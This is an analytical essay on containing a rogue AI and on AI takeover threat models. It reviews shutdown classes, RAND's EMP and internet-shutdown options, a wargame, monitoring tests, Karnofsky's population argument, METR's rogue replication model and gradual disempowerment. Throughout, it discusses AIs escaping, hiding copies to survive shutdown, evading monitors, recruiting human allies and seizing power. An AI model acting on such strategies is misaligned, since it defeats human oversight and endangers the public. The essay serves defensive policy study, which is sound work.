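Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre, and the developer can usually carry them out without outside help. The responses to the break-ins of 2026 were on roughly this scale.

Class 1 includes closing whole groups of data centres, cutting networks and disabling robots. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require closing only two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many. Authorities might therefore have to go straight from isolating a building to disrupting a country's networks. Even that would work only if the AI depended on equipment the authorities could reach, and some copies might be on ordinary people's devices.

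Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. It would disrupt food, water and medical supplies, probably for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control permanently. He wants leaders to have extremely strong evidence before they order it, but admits they may not get that evidence quickly. They might also be unable to contact the people who run the power stations.

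Some of these measures could be automatic. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading goes outside its safe range. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems that react to one another faster than people can follow. These breakers should disconnect the AI if they fail or if somebody tampers with them. He prefers deliberate steps against a hostile AI. People would keep each step in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could be catastrophic.

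Gruetzemacher also suggests that leaders should move up a class when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the next class would cause. This is sensible if it refers to expected damage, but waiting until that much damage had already happened would be dangerous. He describes a short period when a capable AI has escaped but hasn't yet secured spare computers. The AI is easiest to contain then, and it may not have done much visible harm.

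### A contained AI could come back

Containment stops an AI from acting but may not delete it. Copies might remain on computers that people switched off or disconnected, and could start again once the power and networks returned. People would then be about where they started, except that the AI might have learned how they respond. In the repair model used earlier for the CrowdStrike and NotPetya recoveries, containment reduces the attacker's daily rate of retaking machines to zero. If copies survive, the rate rises again when people lift the restrictions.

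Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second step, threat neutralisation, in which people find and remove the AI before they restore normal service. They might first restart computers in a limited "safe mode", or restore power while leaving the networks off.

Defenders would struggle to know when the search was complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has hidden 10,000 copies and each search finds 99% of those remaining. The first search leaves 100, the second leaves one, and a third will probably find that one. But if a single weakness in the search software stops it from recognising 100 of the copies, repeating the search won't find them.

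Replacing the computers and network equipment would be the surest way to remove the AI. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to existential. A surviving AI would probably stay quiet, and people without working networks would badly want to believe it was gone.

### RAND's three last resorts

Some countermeasures could in principle work without anyone finding every copy of the AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that might have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice. It assumes that the AI is an imminent, catastrophic threat and has spread, or is about to spread, around the world.

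The most drastic of the three is an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions. Vermeer estimates that producing a strong pulse over a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The United States has more warheads than that, but he says one would have to assume, among other things, that their designs are suitable and that there are enough vehicles to deliver them.

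Nobody knows how many computers the explosions would disable, and Vermeer thinks nobody would find out until someone set one off. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, and data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. The pulse could do more damage to the power grid. That would also deprive the AI of electricity, but it could leave people without power for months.

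A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. An AI with shielded robots and stored backups might recover first. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that authorities would do better to cut the power to the data centres if they knew which ones to target.

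Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it may be impossible to do completely. Governments have shut it down within their own countries. In January 2011, Egypt's government told its internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline within about an hour and stayed offline for five days. But Egypt had only a few large providers. The global internet has no central switch, and most of the largest network companies are probably outside the United States.

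Vermeer considers the system that translates website names into numerical addresses an easier target. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If all 12 switched off their servers, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day. But people need the names much more than software does, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

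Physically disconnecting cables would be more reliable, but more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned, and networks exchange traffic at over 1,000 places. Closing the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some, so this would slow a rogue AI but not isolate it.

A long internet shutdown would disrupt payments, emergency services and the control of some infrastructure. The people trying to remove the AI would also have to work offline.

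The third option is to send specialised AI against a rogue AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Neither exists, but both would probably do less damage to infrastructure than the other options. Vermeer also considers them more likely to work, though highly speculative.

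The restrictions that keep a hunter under control might also make it too weak to win, but without them people might have two rogue AIs to deal with. The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power, because its owners could run it on whole data centres while its opponent had to steal capacity from many separate machines. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for removing an AI that people had already contained, since the tools couldn't quickly cut off its power or networks.

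Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. Gruetzemacher reaches similar conclusions, but he peer-reviewed Vermeer's study and built on it, so his agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The study is good evidence that the United States, acting alone and at short notice, couldn't count on stopping an AI that had spread worldwide. It is weaker evidence about containment in general, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Many countries taking such measures together might succeed where a single country would fail.

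### Deaths from containment belong in the toll

If people switch off a city's power to stop an AI and a patient on a ventilator dies, the AI hasn't killed that patient directly. But the death wouldn't have happened without the loss of control, so an estimate of its harm should include it:

total deaths = deaths the AI causes + deaths that containment causes

Cutting the power to stop a rogue AI could easily kill more people than the AI had. If a one-day national blackout in the United States killed people at the same rate as New York's 2003 blackout, about 3,400 would die. If the AI had killed 500 people before authorities cut the power, the blackout would account for nearly nine-tenths of the deaths.

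That wouldn't necessarily make the response a mistake. If leaders care only about the number of deaths, they should act when

p × q × H > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, q is the chance that containment works, H is the number of deaths it would prevent if it worked, and C is the number it would cause.

Suppose a one-day blackout would kill 3,400 people and has an even chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill a million. The blackout is worth ordering if the chance that the threat is real is more than about 0.7%. Now suppose the blackout has to last for months and would kill 2 million people. Even if leaders were certain the threat was real, a blackout with the same chance of success would be worth ordering only if it would prevent more than 4 million deaths if it succeeded.

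The formula leaves out the possibility that nobody could ever regain control. A leader who cared about future generations might accept far more deaths to prevent that.

Preparing for the shutdown would reduce C. Gruetzemacher recommends securing food, medicine and backup power, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown that people can survive. He argues that these preparations might also deter an AI considering an attack, since it would have more reason to expect a shutdown. The deterrence argument is speculative because nobody knows how such an AI would weigh the risk, but the supplies would also be useful in other disasters, such as hurricanes.

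### RAND's simulated crisis

Leaders need to know what they are facing to weigh the costs of containment, and RAND tested how they might decide without that knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of senior national security officials advising the president.

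The four groups had 11 to 14 players each, 50 in total. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the last group had worked in government, but only one person in the third group had.

At the start, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, drones, robots, water and power across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

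In the first round, the players couldn't tell who had attacked or whether more attacks were coming. They didn't know which connected machines were most vulnerable, which infrastructure to unplug first, or how much harm their own emergency measures would do. In the second round, they knew the attacker was an AI but didn't know its goals, and it didn't communicate with them.

The response depended on attribution (working out who was responsible for the attack). If China was responsible, the players would consider it an act of war and want to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the players would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the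 same time.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the government's ability to shut down connected machines was poor, and they weren't sure a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, and some of those companies were abroad.

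Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Smith and colleagues report that many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively if a rogue AI was responsible. This is weak evidence for a forecast, because the players were given a scenario in which the AI had already spread around the world. Their need to know who or what was responsible is more convincing, because they discussed it in all four runs and it followed from the choices they faced.

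The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that attribution can take days. A rogue AI might have no developer able or willing to identify it, and it could plant evidence blaming another country. The players wanted a back channel to China for such a crisis. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 could serve as one if each government trusts what the other tells it.

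### Can physical limits restrain a superintelligence?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. If people build safeguards on those limits, they don't have to be cleverer than the AI to contain it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that perfect defence is possible.

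In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add defences such as storing their keys offline, shielding their equipment and using stronger encryption. Their last defence is a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message that they use only once.

A one-letter message shows why this works. Alice picks a random number from 0 to 25 and moves her letter that many places through the alphabet, returning to A after Z. If AIvan intercepts the letter Q, the original could have been any of the 26 letters, and the Q doesn't make any of them more likely. In general,

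P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

AIvan can't learn anything about the message's content from the intercepted text. No amount of intelligence or computing power can change this, because the text doesn't contain that information.

AIvan could still steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, particularly if several people have to agree. Suppose AIvan must persuade four guards and has a 20% chance with each. If the chances are independent, it succeeds one time in 625. If the same lie would fool all four, its chance could be as high as 20%, so the guards need separate ways to check what it tells them.

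The Existential Risk Observatory, which earlier disputed RAND's finding on extinction, agrees that the idea deserves serious work. Its reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, explains that defences around possible targets would protect people whether a careless company, a hostile state or an AI caused the attack. Making one company's models safe can't do that, because someone else may release a dangerous model openly.

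But the reply argues that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND recommends. Keeping computers off the internet didn't stop Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010. The reply adds that people can be manipulated into bypassing encryption and shielding, and that a rogue AI might need very little bandwidth.

Stuxnet shows that disconnecting a computer doesn't make it safe. But its makers needed somebody to carry it inside, probably on a USB stick, and they designed it for one particular kind of plant. This fits Vermeer and Heitzenrater's more modest claim that good defences make attacks slower, costlier and easier to detect.

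The reply's objection about speed is stronger. RAND's approach depends on repeatedly checking and improving defences, which may take years. If AI capabilities jumped within weeks, most of that work would come too late. Even the slower progress of recent years has been too fast for some defenders, as attacks on poorly protected American waterworks showed in 2026.

Scale is also a problem, because a society would have to protect waterworks, factories, weapons, food supplies and vehicles, as well as a few important secrets. In the example with four guards, an AI that tried the same approach at 1,000 similar sites would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. But it would fail at nearly all of them, and guards who refused could report it. The defence would then depend on whether anyone compared the reports and warned the remaining sites in time.

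According to the reply, governments are unlikely to do this work while many leaders don't take the threat seriously. The reply also says, correctly, that encryption wouldn't help against a weapon based on science that people haven't discovered yet. But an AI would still need materials, energy and time to build such a weapon, and the physical limits apply to those too.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are probably right that intelligence alone can't defeat every safeguard. This matters most for a small number of important controls. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should need regular authorisation from human-controlled equipment, and that power systems should have shutdown switches that no cyberattack can bypass, with two people needed to restart them. Protecting a few thousand switches this way is much more plausible than protecting every machine an AI might attack.

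### What preparations existed by late 2026?

AI companies have made some of the most concrete preparations. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause an agent's activity when the company's monitoring system raises an alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, but staff could still wrongly dismiss an alarm, as they did in June. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems.

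A shutdown rule helps only if monitoring detects the misbehaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. The attacks were designed to test the system, so it wouldn't necessarily miss half of all ordinary misbehaviour. But a rogue AI would presumably try to avoid detection too.

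Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one agent or every agent on a company's account by blocking their credentials. This might help inside a company, but it wouldn't stop an AI from using stolen credentials elsewhere. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. That would reach an AI wherever it had copied itself, but only once these chips had replaced existing ones and every country with access to advanced chips had agreed to use them.

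Laws mostly required companies to report incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attack on Hugging Face spread faster than that, so even a 24-hour report might come after the best time to act. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down every copy of a model under their control.

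The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order could take a dangerous model off the market, but it wouldn't stop a copy that had escaped from the company.

Emergency plans were less developed. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to include AI in their procedures for cyber incidents. This is a useful start, but it is far from a plan for shutting down networks or power.

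Governments' secret preparations are hard to judge. Gruetzemacher writes that the public can't tell whether the US Department of Homeland Security has plans that would work if the whole country lost critical infrastructure. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. There is also little agreement about which laws would help. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts because it was still unclear how effective the available legal and policy measures were.

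The US government has some emergency powers it might use for a shutdown. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications networks during a war or a threat of war, but lawyers disagree about how far this applies to the internet. A 2015 law lets the energy secretary give emergency orders to grid operators once the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a cyberattack.

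Congress wrote the 2015 law to keep the grid working. An order to disconnect a data centre that an AI was using to attack the grid would probably fit that purpose. It is much less clear that the energy secretary could use the law to black out a whole region because an AI was running there.

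## Would an AI have to kill many people to take power?

The Existential Risk Observatory objects to RAND's work on extinction, arguing that conquerors seldom kill more than a small part of a population. They destroy its ability to resist, and the survivors obey. If an AI could do the same, an attack that killed few people could still be decisive, and low estimates of deaths from cars, drones and blackouts would give little reassurance.

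The odds that well-known researchers give for "doom" from AI may cover losing control as well as dying. Axios points out that some people mean extinction by the word, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Neither range is an estimate of how many people would die, and Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses.

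### Rotterdam, May 1940

The Observatory's main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam. It killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The deaths amounted to 0.013% of the population, which the Observatory rounds to 0.01%. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people.

The count of 1,150 deaths covers several days of bombing and fighting in the city, including 711 deaths in the main raid on 14 May. It excludes soldiers who died elsewhere in the country, probably around 2,000. Even if 5,000 people had died, that would have been less than 0.06% of the population, and the Observatory's point would stand.

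The bigger problem is that Germany was also invading on the ground. It had committed about 150,000 soldiers, 159 tanks and 1,200 modern aircraft to the invasion, and its armoured forces had entered the core of the country the day before the raid. The Dutch air force had practically ceased to exist. The raid did make a difference in Rotterdam, where the two sides were at a stalemate, but the city's commander was already exchanging messages with the Germans about surrender when the bombs fell. Germany then threatened to bomb Utrecht. The Dutch commanders couldn't stop the bombers and had little hope of stopping the army, so they gave up.

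Deaths on this scale don't produce a surrender by themselves. COVID-19 has killed at least 7 million people, several times the million deaths that the Rotterdam ratio implies for the whole world. No government handed over its country as a result, because there was nobody to surrender to.

The Observatory also argues that an AI in control could kill everyone later. The Dutch example partly supports this. The occupation killed far more people than the invasion had, and by 1945 more than 200,000 Dutch people had died, about half of them Jews whom the occupiers murdered. Estimating the deaths needed to take power therefore doesn't help predict how many would follow.

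### Other countries that came under bombardment

One surrender is a small sample, but many studies have examined whether bombing makes governments give in. The best known is *Bombing to Win* (1996), in which the political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 air campaigns, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. He argued that air power succeeds when it attacks the enemy's military strategy, not its economy, people or leaders. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), an article looking back on the book, he writes that punishing civilians is "rarely, if ever, effective". He argues that success usually comes from "denial", which means convincing the enemy that it can't win whatever it does.

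Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, statistically analyzed every attempt at coercion by air from 1917 to 1999. Governments were more likely to concede if their armed forces were vulnerable, but it made no difference whether their civilians were. Of the 53 attempts, 19 (36%) succeeded, according to a passage from the study quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, which an AI trying to rule would demand of every government in the world.

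Some military historians think Pape undervalues bombing away from the battlefield. Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, point to the Kosovo war of 1999, in which the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic moved towards negotiation only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. Pape thinks Milosevic was more afraid of an invasion, since NATO had put over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. Either explanation helps the Observatory's argument, because NATO's bombs killed only about 500 Serbian civilians. But Milosevic gave up one province and stayed in power. The critics also agree with Pape that bombing civilians to turn them against their leaders is unlikely to work.

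The table compares some well-known cases. The shares are approximate, and historians' estimates for Germany and Japan vary a lot.

| Country | Share of the population killed by bombing | Enemy ground forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1940 | 0.01% | Already in the country | Surrendered in five days |
| Britain, 1940–45 | 0.13% | Never landed | Fought on |
| Germany, 1940–45 | About 0.5% | Invaded and occupied it | Fought until its armies collapsed |
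| Japan, 1944–45 | 0.3% to 1% | Preparing to invade the main islands | Surrendered before the invasion |
| Serbia, 1999 | 0.005% | On Kosovo's borders | Gave up Kosovo |

Britain lost about ten times the Dutch share and didn't surrender. Japan best supports the Observatory's argument, because it gave up its home islands before an army had landed on them. But historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs, the naval blockade and the Soviet Union's entry into the war each contributed, and the Allies also had an invasion force ready.

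The most recent test is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026. The opening airstrikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and dozens of senior officials. In CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*, Pape predicted that this wouldn't bring down the government and said that toppling a regime with air power alone "has never worked". *The US and Israel tried to topple Iran's government* (Keath and Rising, 2026) reported that a core of generals and clerics was still running the country six months later. *Iran's hardliners see a weakened Trump* (Salem, 2026) reported that by November some hardliners believed they had won and wanted more in return for ending the war.

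Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,700, or less than 0.01% of the population. That is a smaller share than in the Netherlands, so Iran is not a counterexample to the Observatory's ratio. But it shows that an attacker can kill a country's ruler and many of the people around him without gaining control of the country.

In Venezuela, by contrast, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro and the United States installed an interim leader who has cooperated with it, as CBS News also notes. Far fewer people died than in Iran. But this still required soldiers to seize Maduro and someone in Caracas willing to take the job on American terms.

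### Could an AI hold a country?

An occupying army can search houses, guard fuel depots and arrest the people who organise resistance. An AI today would have few machines that could do this. Only tens of thousands of humanoid robots exist, and most armed drones need soldiers to prepare them. Aircraft and drones can punish a town for disobeying, but punishment has the worst record of any coercive strategy.

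An AI might get round this by using local allies, who did the fighting on the ground in several of the successes Pape describes. In Afghanistan in 2001, about 25,000 Taliban troops were holding the north. Their front lines collapsed within days once American special forces began directing airstrikes to support the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force that was already fighting them. An AI that could offer useful weapons or information to one side in an existing conflict might get an army in the same way, and its allies might not know who was helping them.

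A coup is probably a closer parallel than an invasion. In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew their government in a day, and only a handful of people died. Portugal then had about as many people as the Netherlands had in 1940. The plotters didn't have to defeat the rest of the army, because most of it wouldn't fight for the old government. If an AI could give orders through officials whom soldiers and police already obeyed, it could start with nearly everything an occupying army provides. The number of deaths might then be close to zero, and the Rotterdam ratio would be far too high an estimate.

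Keeping power is harder than taking it. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, 20 years after losing it, and Portugal had several changes of government and another attempted coup within two years of its 1974 coup. An AI's human allies can change sides, particularly if they find out that they are working for an AI. An AI would have an advantage over human rulers, who grow old and have to trust their successors, because it could keep running indefinitely and copy itself. But the outcome would be decisive only if the AI survived every later attempt to remove it.

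The research on coercion also suggests that to break resistance, an AI would have to persuade people that they couldn't switch it off. Killing a million people at random wouldn't do that, and might make the others more willing to put up with the disruption of a shutdown. The AI might be able to persuade them without killing anyone, by capturing the organisations able to carry out the shutdown.

An AI therefore wouldn't have to reach the Observatory's 0.01% to take power. The death toll in the examples ranges from almost nobody to more than one person in 200, depending mainly on who was there to enforce the surrender.

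### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a separate argument about where an AI would get the strength to enforce anything. He made it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Karnofsky thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Most earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence that could outwit everybody and invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems with human-like planning and research skills coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he considers only whether they would succeed. He leaves why they might do this for later posts.

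His starting point is that developing an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Once a company had trained a system that could do any job a person can do remotely, it could use the same computers to run a great many copies. The number follows from a simple division:

copies for one year = operations used in training / (operations per second for one copy × 31.5 million seconds)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra on when very powerful AI might arrive, and chose values for an early arrival, around 2036. Training would take 10^30 operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. These inputs give about 317 million copies, which he rounds to 300 million. That is about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age, and more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces.

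These copies could then earn money, rent more computers, and research ways to run AI more cheaply, which would allow still more copies, perhaps billions. They could recruit human allies and obtain property where nobody would shut them down. As AI spread through the economy, they might also be operating many of the world's robots and weapons. They could gain all this before attacking anyone. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

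He compares the situation to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would be right to worry about them, even though they had no bodies on Earth.

### Do the numbers still work?

The largest training runs that outsiders had estimated by 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers usually don't publish this figure, and the runs behind the best models of 2026 may have been several times larger.

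The computing power needed to run an AI depends on the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, a language model performs roughly two operations per parameter it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second needs about 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure. A model that used ten times as many parameters at the same speed would match it.

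| | Training (operations) | One copy (operations per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions | 10^30 | 10^14 | About 317 million |
| Large 2025 run, large model | 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | About 160,000 |
| Large 2025 run, smaller model | 5 × 10^26 | 10^13 | About 1.6 million |

By these estimates, the 2025 numbers are between 200 and 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's, but he was describing a system that might exist in 2036. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year for much of the past 15 years. At that rate, it would reach 10^30 operations in the early 2030s, although the electricity and money might run out first.

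The computers used for training are also a small share of the computers that exist. By the end of 2025 the world probably had the equivalent of more than 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that can do about 10^15 operations per second. If each ran at a fifth of its top speed, it could support two of Karnofsky's copies, so together they could run 20 million. Each copy would work more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee, because it doesn't sleep. So his conclusion that AIs could become a large workforce very soon after reaching human level is plausible, even if his exact number is too high for today's hardware.

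It is much less clear how many of the copies would join an attack. In the terms used for cars and robots, 300 million is the exposure, and the reach is the number that would act against people at the same time. Copies of one model share any flaw in its goals, so the reach could be a very large part of the exposure, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. But the agents in that attack all came from one developer, whereas Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs across the world coordinating, including those people would be using to defend themselves. He accepts that competing AIs could keep one another in check if they didn't cooperate against humans.

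The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a large population of AIs would be secure. Karnofsky concedes that people could turn off the servers, which would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks so many of them would "likely be able to find some way" to protect themselves. That may be true, but numbers alone don't establish it, because if 300 million copies are in 100 data centres, people have to find and disconnect the data centres, not each copy.

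### METR's analysis of a self-supporting population

In November 2024, the research organisation METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of AI agents that have escaped their developers' control and must earn money to pay for their own computers. METR saw no decisive barrier to these agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people, and thought the authorities might struggle to shut down copies running on many hidden groups of computers.

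A rough calculation suggests that rogue AIs might earn enough to pay for their own chips. Renting an H100 for $2 to $3 an hour costs about $18,000 to $26,000 a year. If one chip runs two copies, each copy has to earn about $9,000 to $13,000 a year to cover its costs. A copy that could do the work of a software engineer could earn several times that and spend the surplus on more copies. But a million copies would need 500,000 chips, which would cost $9 billion to $13 billion a year. Few companies rent out chips on that scale, and they would probably want to know who the customer was.

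METR was analysing agents that didn't yet exist. In the incidents of 2026, agents got into outside computers, which makes the first part of the threat more credible. But developers paid to run those agents, so the incidents are little evidence about whether an independent population could survive and grow.

### Who would run the power stations?

The main reply to these arguments is that an AI depends on human labour. People operate power stations, drill for gas and repair power lines. They make chips in factories that depend on thousands of specialised suppliers in many countries. If an AI killed those people, or made them refuse to work, it would soon stop running.

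Electricity would be the first problem, because a power grid without operators or fuel deliveries would probably fail within days. Some data centres with their own solar panels and batteries might last longer, but they could run only a fraction of the AI's copies. By comparison, if one chip in ten failed every year and nobody replaced any, half would still be working after six and a half years.

The blog post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* uses this to separate three outcomes. Without robots, an AI could kill everybody, but it would kill itself too. It could also rule over people without killing them, which wouldn't require robots. Only an AI that wanted to rule a world without people would need machines that could do all the work. The post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) is much more pessimistic but reaches a similar view. It says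 that a sufficiently advanced AI would easily defeat humanity, but that automating the economy would be harder than killing people.

This reply is a good reason to doubt that an AI with any interest in its own survival would try to kill everyone soon. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could rule people, since rulers have always depended on the work of the people they ruled. A power-station engineer who believes the orders come from the usual managers will keep working, and one who knows they come from an AI may keep working too if they have a family to feed.

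An AI's need for human workers doesn't protect everyone equally. Suppose an AI needed 100 million people (an invented number, a little over 1% of humanity) to run its power supply, mines, factories and transport, and to grow food for those workers. It would have a practical reason to keep those people alive, but no such reason to spare the other 8.1 billion. Killing the others would still be dangerous for the AI, because the workers would have friends and relatives among the dead and might stop work or sabotage the equipment.

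Workers who can refuse do have some power over a ruler, as the occupied Netherlands also shows. In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike, and about 30,000 workers stopped work. Germany responded by bringing in its own staff to keep military trains moving and blocking food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. The strike did the Dutch great harm, and it hurt the occupiers less than it might have because they had replacements.

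An AI without robots could not replace the people who run power stations, so a strike there could shut it down. But the strikers would have to know they were working for the AI, agree to act together and survive without electricity themselves. Their advantage would also shrink as robots improved. An AI that understood this would have a reason to avoid attention and stay useful until it no longer needed people.

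### Losing control without an attack

The argument from dependence assumes that the AI has to build a substitute for human labour secretly or by force, but companies are openly trying to build one because it would be profitable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control in this way even if no AI attacked them or planned to seize power.

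Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them partly by deliberate choices, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy something. A second influence, which the researchers think is easier to overlook, is that institutions need people to work, fight, pay taxes and buy things, so an institution that treats people badly enough will eventually fail. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

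If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that second influence weakens. A company that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Young people have less reason to learn skills that a machine will soon have, which makes it even easier for companies to choose AI over people. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less need to keep its citizens productive or content. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money to influence laws and public opinion.

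Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 90% of an economy worth 100 units, and it grows to 1,000 units, of which they direct 18%. They now have 180 units instead of 90, but AI systems make most of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

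The International AI Safety Report would call this a passive loss of control, which its definition leaves out, and no AI involved would have to be rogue. But if people could never regain their influence, the outcome would be decisive in the sense used here. The formulas for estimating deaths from an attack would give zero deaths for most of the process. Apollo Research's scale would also miss the harm, because it measures harm in dollars and the economy would be growing. Labour's share of income would be more informative than a count of connected cars, though it could fall for other reasons, and it doesn't show who makes the important decisions.

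Dependence on labour may matter less than this argument requires. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. It has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s, and its government needs its citizens' taxes less than most, but it remains a democracy. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, police and army, and the paper is about a future in which AI could do that work too. No country has been in that position, so history can't settle the matter.

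In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating risks, describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says their scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest, political conflict and people's dislike of having their choices taken away. He expects serious disruption before AI becomes powerful enough to displace everyone, because people will react to what they think is coming.

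This criticism of the smooth version of the story is convincing. The incidents of 2026 had modest consequences, yet California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over them. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but conclude only that people might not. However, Jedlička doesn't claim that the conflict would end well, and a society could fight bitterly over AI without taking back any control from it.

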